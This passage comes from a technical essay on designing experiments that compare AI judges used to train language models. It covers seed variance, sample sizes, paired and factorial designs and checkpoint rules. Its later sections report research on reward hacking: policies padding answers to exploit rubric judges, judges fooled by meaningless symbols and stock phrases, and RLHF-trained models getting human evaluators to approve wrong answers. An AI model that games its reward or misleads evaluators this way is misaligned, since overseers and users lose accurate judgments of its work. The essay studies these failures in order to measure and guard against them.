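The estimated effect would be 1 point instead of 4. In general, if a share s of the gain spills over, the estimate is (1 − s) times the true effect. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many observations. If all of the gain spills over, the two halves improve equally no matter how different the judges are. The team also can't compare the judges on new problems, because the run produces only one policy.

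Spillover can be large. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction, accuracy on real problems still rose sharply in the best run. Interference can inflate an estimate as well as shrink it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models human judges who decide some cases with an algorithm's advice and others without it. The mix of cases influences their decisions, so the usual estimate of the advice's effect can be too low or too high. Something similar could happen in policy training if the two judges' rewards pulled the shared weights in opposite directions.

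Requests are a much better unit to randomize in best-of-n selection, where the weights never change. The system assigns one of the two judges at random to pick the answer to each request, then records the user's rating. A whole conversation should get the same judge, because each message may depend on the previous answer. If a gold evaluator can grade every candidate, random assignment is unnecessary, since both judges can choose from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with 200 science and 200 medical questions. On average, the answers their judges picked scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. But these results are about selection, and the Llama-based judges that were best at selecting answers for a Tulu policy were poor at training it.

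Companies can also randomise users in a live A/B test, giving each user one of two finished policies. Frick and colleagues collected blind votes in a similar way, with a random pair of models for each battle. Such tests compare policies precisely, but not the judges that trained them. Suppose 100,000 users rate each policy as pass or fail and about half the ratings are passes. The difference in pass rates then has a standard error of 0.22 points. If results also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs will have a standard deviation of 1.41 points from seeds alone, and adding users can't reduce that. The test could therefore show almost for certain that one policy is better without showing which judge to use for the next run.

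### How many runs?

The required number of runs depends on the size of the effect, Δ, and on the seed SD, σ, which is the standard deviation of results between runs that differ only in their seed. With n runs per judge, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

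n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Verma (2026) applies this formula in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on a small budget. With a seed SD of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point effect takes 44, and a 2-point effect takes almost 100.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of verdict formats, policies scored an average of 0.285 on a medical test when gpt-oss-20b gave ratings and 0.280 when it gave true-or-false verdicts. The larger of the two standard deviations across seeds was 0.006. If the true effect is 0.005, the formula gives 15.7 × (0.006/0.005)², or about 23 runs per format and 46 in total. Each large ablation run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took 16,000 GPU-hours, so 46 runs of that size would take 736,000.

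The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when its answer is very small. The 1.96 is correct only if the team knows σ, but the team estimates σ from the same few runs. A t-test accounts for this by requiring a larger difference, 2.78 standard errors with three runs per arm and 4.30 with two.

| Effect as a multiple of the seed SD | Runs per arm by the formula | Power with that many runs | Runs per arm for 80% power with a t-test |
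|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 23 | 79% | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 66% | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 39% | 4 |

For an effect four times the seed SD, the formula gives a single run per arm, which provides no information about σ at all.

A seed SD estimated from a small pilot is also unreliable. If a team estimates an SD of 0.006 from three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.003 to 0.038. For an effect of 0.005, the formula would give anything from 6 to almost 900 runs per arm. Planning for a larger SD than the pilot estimate is safer.

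No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI judges to this many training runs, and comparisons of judges often use only one seed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two judges using one seed. The policy trained with the preferred judge scored 1.3 points higher on MATH-500, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the paper makes no claim about which judge trains better policies. That interval covers only evaluation noise, not variation between training runs. The intervals in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leave out this variation, because they come from resampling 100 test prompts.

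Larger experiments have used other kinds of reward. *WATERFALL* (2026) trained policies with ten candidate reward functions, using ten seeds per function in three environments and five in a fourth. Mao and colleagues used coin-toss rewards and trained up to 32 copies of a model per condition.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

Several papers report standard deviations across seeds for reinforcement learning. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) compare a modified form of GRPO with the original, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code. All three used three seeds per condition.

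| Source | Model size (billion parameters) | Outcome | Seed SD (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 | Average of six maths benchmarks | 0.46 and 0.44 |
| *QLPO* | 3 and 7 | Average of five benchmarks | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 and 32 | One coding benchmark | 0.7–1.0 and up to 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 and 1.7 | Single tests scored with rubrics | 0.2–7.1 |

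Most of Zhang and colleagues' seed SDs are below 1.5 points. The 7.1 comes from one policy trained with ratings from the small Qwen judge, which averaged 0.400 on a science test (seed SD 0.071), compared with 0.371 (seed SD 0.021) after training with true-or-false verdicts. That gap is one of the largest between the two formats, but with these SDs it would take about 50 runs per format to confirm. A team therefore has to measure the seed SD for its own policy, judge and test instead of using another paper's.

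"Changing the seed" also means different things in different studies. In *WinDOM* (2026), it changed which 8,000 prompts the policy trained on, their order and the random sampling of answers. In *LODESTAR* (2026), it changed only how the training questions were grouped and ordered, which gave an SD of 0.54 points. Repeating a run with the same seed still changed the average score by 0.10 points, because of rounding differences, random sampling and how the work was spread across machines.

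Some of the apparent variation between seeds comes from noise in the final test. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares the sets of problems that models trained with different seeds find difficult. Testing a single model twice, with fresh answers each time, reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds. Where evaluation noise is this large, collecting more answers per question takes little compute and reduces the number of training runs needed. Changes to training can also reduce the variation. Verma found that storing weights in a compressed 4-bit format cut the seed SD to about a third, so one comparison needed six or seven runs instead of 56. But the 4-bit set-up may not respond to a judge in the same way as the set-up the developer intends to use.

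An SD can be a poor summary if a few runs improve sharply and the rest don't. In the stored-answer experiment by Mao and colleagues, the later OLMo-2 checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average when it learned from the earlier one's answers. One of the 16 runs reached 80% and accounts for 4.2 of those points. The sample-size formula works badly for results like these. The team should plot every run, and may learn more by comparing how often each judge's runs improve sharply.

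### Pairing runs by seed

Much of the variation between seeds may be common to both judges, for example because an unlucky prompt order slows every policy. A paired design removes this shared part. For each seed, the team trains one policy with j and one with k, using a coin toss to decide which judge gets which machine and start time, and then analyses the differences within pairs. With σ_d for the standard deviation of those differences, the number of pairs is

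n = 7.84 × (σ_d/Δ)²

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the modified method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three paired seeds with the smaller model. These differences have an SD of 0.17. The two methods' seed SDs imply an SD of 0.76 for differences between unpaired runs, so pairing reduced the required number of runs about twentyfold. With the larger model, it reduced the number about fivefold. Both reductions are rough estimates because each comes from three pairs.

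Pairing doesn't always help, because the policies start to write different answers after the first update, and the same random numbers then have different effects. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares another modification of GRPO with the original on three seeds. The differences in first-attempt accuracy were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, with an SD of 0.78, compared with 0.61 expected for unpaired runs. The modified method scored higher only on the seed used for the paper's main experiment, but it scored higher on all three seeds when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct.

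Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat the training seed as the unit of randomisation and test prompts as repeated measurements of the same policy, so adding prompts doesn't add replications. Their pilot compared choosing DPO training prompts by disagreement among judges with choosing them at random. Choosing by disagreement did better on all three seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all three would have the same sign a quarter of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.25. Reaching the 5% level with this test takes at least six pairs of runs, even if the same method does better every time.

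### Crossing judges with policies

An experiment on one starting policy can't show whether the better judge is also better for other policies. In a factorial design, the team trains every policy with every judge. Two judges and two policy families, such as Tulu and Llama Instruct, give four combinations. This design could test whether judges work best on policies of their own lineage.

The average effect of the judge costs no more to estimate this way, provided the seed SD is similar in both families. With σ = 0.006 and Δ = 0.005, about 12 runs for each combination give 24 per judge, roughly the same as before. Finding out whether the effect differs between families is harder. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences:

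[Y(j) − Y(k) for Tulu] − [Y(j) − Y(k) for Llama]

With the same total number of runs, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction of 0.005 would therefore take four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of that size, or about 46 per combination and 184 in all.

*MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support conversations, pairs each of three judges with each of four Qwen policies, with one run per pair, for 12 runs in total. This is enough to average each judge's effect over the four policies. But if a judge does unusually well with one policy, the team can't tell whether the two work well together or the random seed was favorable. Because all four policies are Qwen models, the results are weak evidence about other model families.

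### Equal tuning and a fixed checkpoint rule

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good judges look better. Suppose a team tries ten training settings with its own judge and two with a rival's, and reports the best result for each. If the settings make no real difference and the seed SD is 0.006, the best of ten will exceed the average by about 0.009 and the best of two by about 0.003. The team's judge will appear better by 0.006, which is more than the effect in the sample-size example.

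Giving each judge the same number of trial runs, over settings chosen in advance, removes that advantage. The team then retrains with each judge's best setting on new seeds and reports only those runs. Afrin and Shihab would also match the number of training steps, generated tokens and calls to the judge, unless the goal is to compare judges at equal cost.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change the result. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each trained the same small model with three seeds. On science questions, Codex's models led by 31.6 to 30.1 at the final checkpoint, but Claude Code's models led by 33.3 to 31.6 at the checkpoint with the best score on a proxy test. Three seeds can't establish either lead, because the gaps are 1.4 and 1.8 points and the seed SDs range from 1.1 to 2.7. Still, a team that chose the rule after seeing the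 results could have named either agent the winner. On mathematics, the rule also changed the seed SD of Claude Code's models, from 5.6 points to 1.7, so a team needs to settle the rule before calculating how many runs to make.

A simple rule is to use the final checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, as *LODESTAR* does. Under this rule, any late collapse from reward hacking counts against the judge. A team that will have trusted labels during real training can instead pick the best checkpoint on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set. Both judges then need the same number of checkpoints and the same validation questions, and the validation set must be large enough. Verma once chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points. A leading score of 66.7% fell to 55.6% on 500 questions.

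If a team preregisters the checkpoint rule, the main outcome and the number of runs, as Zhang did for the leaky-test experiment, readers can check that the team didn't choose them after seeing the results.

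## What can a controlled experiment still get wrong?

Suppose a team randomly assigns two judges to 48 training runs, keeps to its preregistered plan and finds that judge j trains better policies than judge k. The choice of judge caused the difference, but the team measured it with one gold evaluator, after one amount of training, on one kind of policy. Changing any of these could shrink or reverse it.

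### The gap between two judges

The gold evaluator is often a second, more expensive language model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini, the proxy judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, both graded the answers.

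Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the divergence to reward hacking, because a constant bias in either judge could not produce it. Let Q be the true quality of the policy's answers at some step, b the proxy judge's bias and c the gold judge's bias. Then

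proxy score = Q + b

gold score = Q + c

gap = b − c

If the biases b and c never change, the two scores rise and fall together, and the gap between them stays the same however large the biases are. Quality cancels out of the gap, so a widening gap shows only that at least one bias has changed. The gold score's decline is evidence of lower quality only if its own bias, c, stayed roughly constant.

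The gold judge's bias could change during training if the policy drifts towards a style that the judge marks down more than it deserves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule this out. On the medical questions, the gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, only 3 points below its peak, so a small change in the judge's bias could account for the whole decline. The peak is also the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, which exaggerates the fall. The science result is harder to explain this way, because the bias would have to change by more than 20 points and the policy's late answers were visibly defective. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

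A changing bias can also hide a decline. If the policy learns tricks that fool both judges, b and c rise together and the gap stays narrow. This probably happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where policies learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. A team can check for either problem by collecting trusted labels at an early and a late checkpoint and comparing the gold judge's mean residuals at the two.

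The remedy in the paper's title leaves a random share of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. With about half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 2.0 points higher on the medical questions and 7.0 points higher on the science questions. The same judges scored every run, so constant biases cancel out of this comparison too, but differences due to chance do not. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The first run with dropout, which produced the paper's largest medical gain, scored 26.2% and the second scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

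### A better judge with the same flawed rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a more accurate judge solves the problem of reward hacking. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results.

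To measure exploitation, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They also had judges rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits the panel rejected (%) | Change in overall quality, rated without the rubric |
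|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 | −2.26 |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 | −1.65 |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The stronger judge won the comparison on both measures, but every policy got worse according to ratings made without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

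The rubrics probably caused much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained medical policy's answers became more complete (+1.07 points) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less factually correct (−0.85). Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward padding. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so their evidence for this explanation is observational.

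The ratings without a rubric also come from language models. Human experts agreed reasonably well with the panel on individual criteria, but that check didn't cover the panel's overall preferences, and some doctors might give completeness more weight than the panel did. The number of incorrect claims rose during training, which suggests that at least part of the decline was real.

### Human evaluators can be misled too

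People who act as the gold evaluator miss errors, especially when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this using tasks with known answers. One group of evaluators had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long story, and another had ten minutes to check a program. Neither group knew which answers were written before PPO training and which were written after.

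The evaluators' approval rate for story answers rose by 9.4 percentage points after the policy was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences. Their approval rate for programs rose by 14.3 points after the policy was trained with a reward for passing two simple tests. The policies' accuracy barely improved, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for the stories and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. A team that relied on human approval would have concluded that training had worked.

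*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that the policy could not have found the right answer to most questions, and that the reward model never saw the stories. Because the policy usually could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, training could improve only how convincing the policy sounded.

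Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn, but not all of the original hacking.

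The re-run covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original study still shows that human approval can rise without accuracy rising, since real people approved more of the wrong answers. But it is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers give the policy and the judge the information each needs.

### Votes, answer keys and other judges

Scoring answers against a key prevents persuasion, because confident writing doesn't change whether an answer matches. But the program that compares answers with the key can make errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, usually because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

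Errors in the answer checker can create a false difference between judges. Suppose two judges train policies that are both right 60% of the time. One judge happens to reward the answer format the checker was designed for, so the checker accepts 99% of that policy's correct answers but only 86% of the other's. The measured accuracies are 59.4% and 51.6%, a difference of almost 8 points. Running more seeds would make this false effect look more certain. A team can reduce the problem by having people read a sample of the rejected answers from each policy.

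A judge from another model family is inexpensive and can grade open-ended answers, but different families share some weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases made judges approve wrong answers. The average false-approval rate was 80.6% for a Llama judge, 66.8% for a Qwen judge and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A policy that learned such a trick from the Llama judge would also score well with the Qwen judge.

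For tasks with definite answers, accuracy against a carefully checked answer key is the best of these outcomes. For open-ended tasks, blind human votes are better evidence of what users like than of whether answers are correct, so a team also needs experts to check a sample without a tight time limit. An effect is more convincing when it appears on outcomes with different weaknesses, because a policy that gains votes while its accuracy stays flat may only have become more persuasive.

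### Judges can swap places as training continues

The amount of training can change which judge is better. Gao and colleagues measured how the gold score changes with optimisation pressure. They used a large reward model as the gold evaluator and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts to act as judges. They measured how far a policy π had moved from its starting point π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

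KL = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

The average is over answers written by π, so KL is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours answers that π₀ was unlikely to write. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, two curves fitted the change in gold score well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the judge's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges generally had a smaller β, so policies optimized against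 them could move further before getting worse.

The curves have two constants, so one judge can be better at first and worse later. In an invented example, judge j has α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, and judge k has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15.

| n | d | Gain in gold score with j | Gain in gold score with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.06 |

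The curves cross at d = 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33, which corresponds to n = 15. A team testing the judges would correctly choose j with four candidates and k with 64. The ranking can also reverse in reinforcement learning. If j has α = 1.0 and β = 0.5, and k has α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, j gives the larger gain until d reaches 2.7. At d = 5, the gain is 0.98 with j and 1.59 with k.

*Rubric Dropout* reports an effect that depends on when training stops. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's best gold score was nearly the same without dropout (31.2%) as with half the criteria dropped (31.5%). The 2-point benefit appeared only after the peak, when the score of the policy trained without dropout fell faster. A developer who can detect the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout.

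Two policies trained for the same number of steps may not have moved equally far from the initial model, because one judge's rewards may change the policy faster. Matching the policies on KL is also imperfect, because some changes raise KL without affecting quality. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raises KL much more than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Measuring the outcome at several checkpoints and reporting the whole curve for each judge is more informative.

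Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a gold evaluator. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the method measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself.

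### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The gold score was the win rate as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The rise and fall of the gold score is therefore better established than the exact formula, and extrapolating far beyond the measured range is risky.

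Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and K is the KL, the best possible gain is roughly proportional to

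√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation can't raise this limit. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of useful KL requires about 2.7 times as much data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained small Qwen3 judges on 600 to 300,000 verdicts from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest judge), though log M without the square root fit that judge's results almost as well (R² = 0.990). The experiments tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers, with no policy training or human preferences.

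The result suggests that two judges trained on different amounts of data may look equally good under light optimisation but differ as optimisation continues. It also means that an experiment doesn't settle whether a judge improves models if developers retrain that judge on new data. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the judge k times at equal intervals would add βd·log k to the gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same each time, but did not test this.

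### Other policies and algorithms

A judge that works for one policy may fail for a stronger one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. As the models writing the solutions became stronger, their mistakes became harder to spot, and the judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions while accepting only a slightly larger share of correct ones.

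Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong solutions a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. If the judge accepted 90% of correct solutions throughout, Youden's index would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, leaving almost no signal for training. An experiment on a weak policy could therefore find a large benefit that disappears with a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they used judges to filter answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B shrank by 76%, because filtering helped the weaker model more. For strong models, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

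These results compare different models, though, not one policy as it improves. As Gupta and Joshi point out, nobody has directly measured whether fixed tests understate the errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from the judge, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, exploitation of GPT-4o mini grew by about 25 points for each of the policies, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger policies did not exploit it less.

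Changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the policy. For example, the judges that selected best for a Tulu policy were poor at training it. Smaller changes to the procedure also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random errors in the reward lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Restoring a clipping rule that the study had left out recovered about 6 points in a short test.

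Controlled experiments have trained few kinds of models, so it is hard to know which findings will transfer. Yang and colleagues trained only Qwen policies, as did Mahmoud and colleagues. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also used a Qwen model, though some trained Llama or OLMo models as well. Qwen models improved with random rewards that did little for most Llama and OLMo models, and they tolerated error rates that made a Llama model collapse. A judge could therefore appear harmless, or even useful, only because the policy was a Qwen model.

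Adding seeds on one model doesn't show how the effect varies across model families. Suppose judge j's advantage over judge k averages 2 points across families, with a standard deviation of 3 points between families. If the variation is normal, k would be the better judge for about a quarter of families. The 48 runs from the start of this section, all on one Qwen model, would measure the effect precisely for that model but not for any other. Six runs per judge on each of four families would take about the same compute if the models are similar in size, and would give at least a rough estimate of how much the effect varies.
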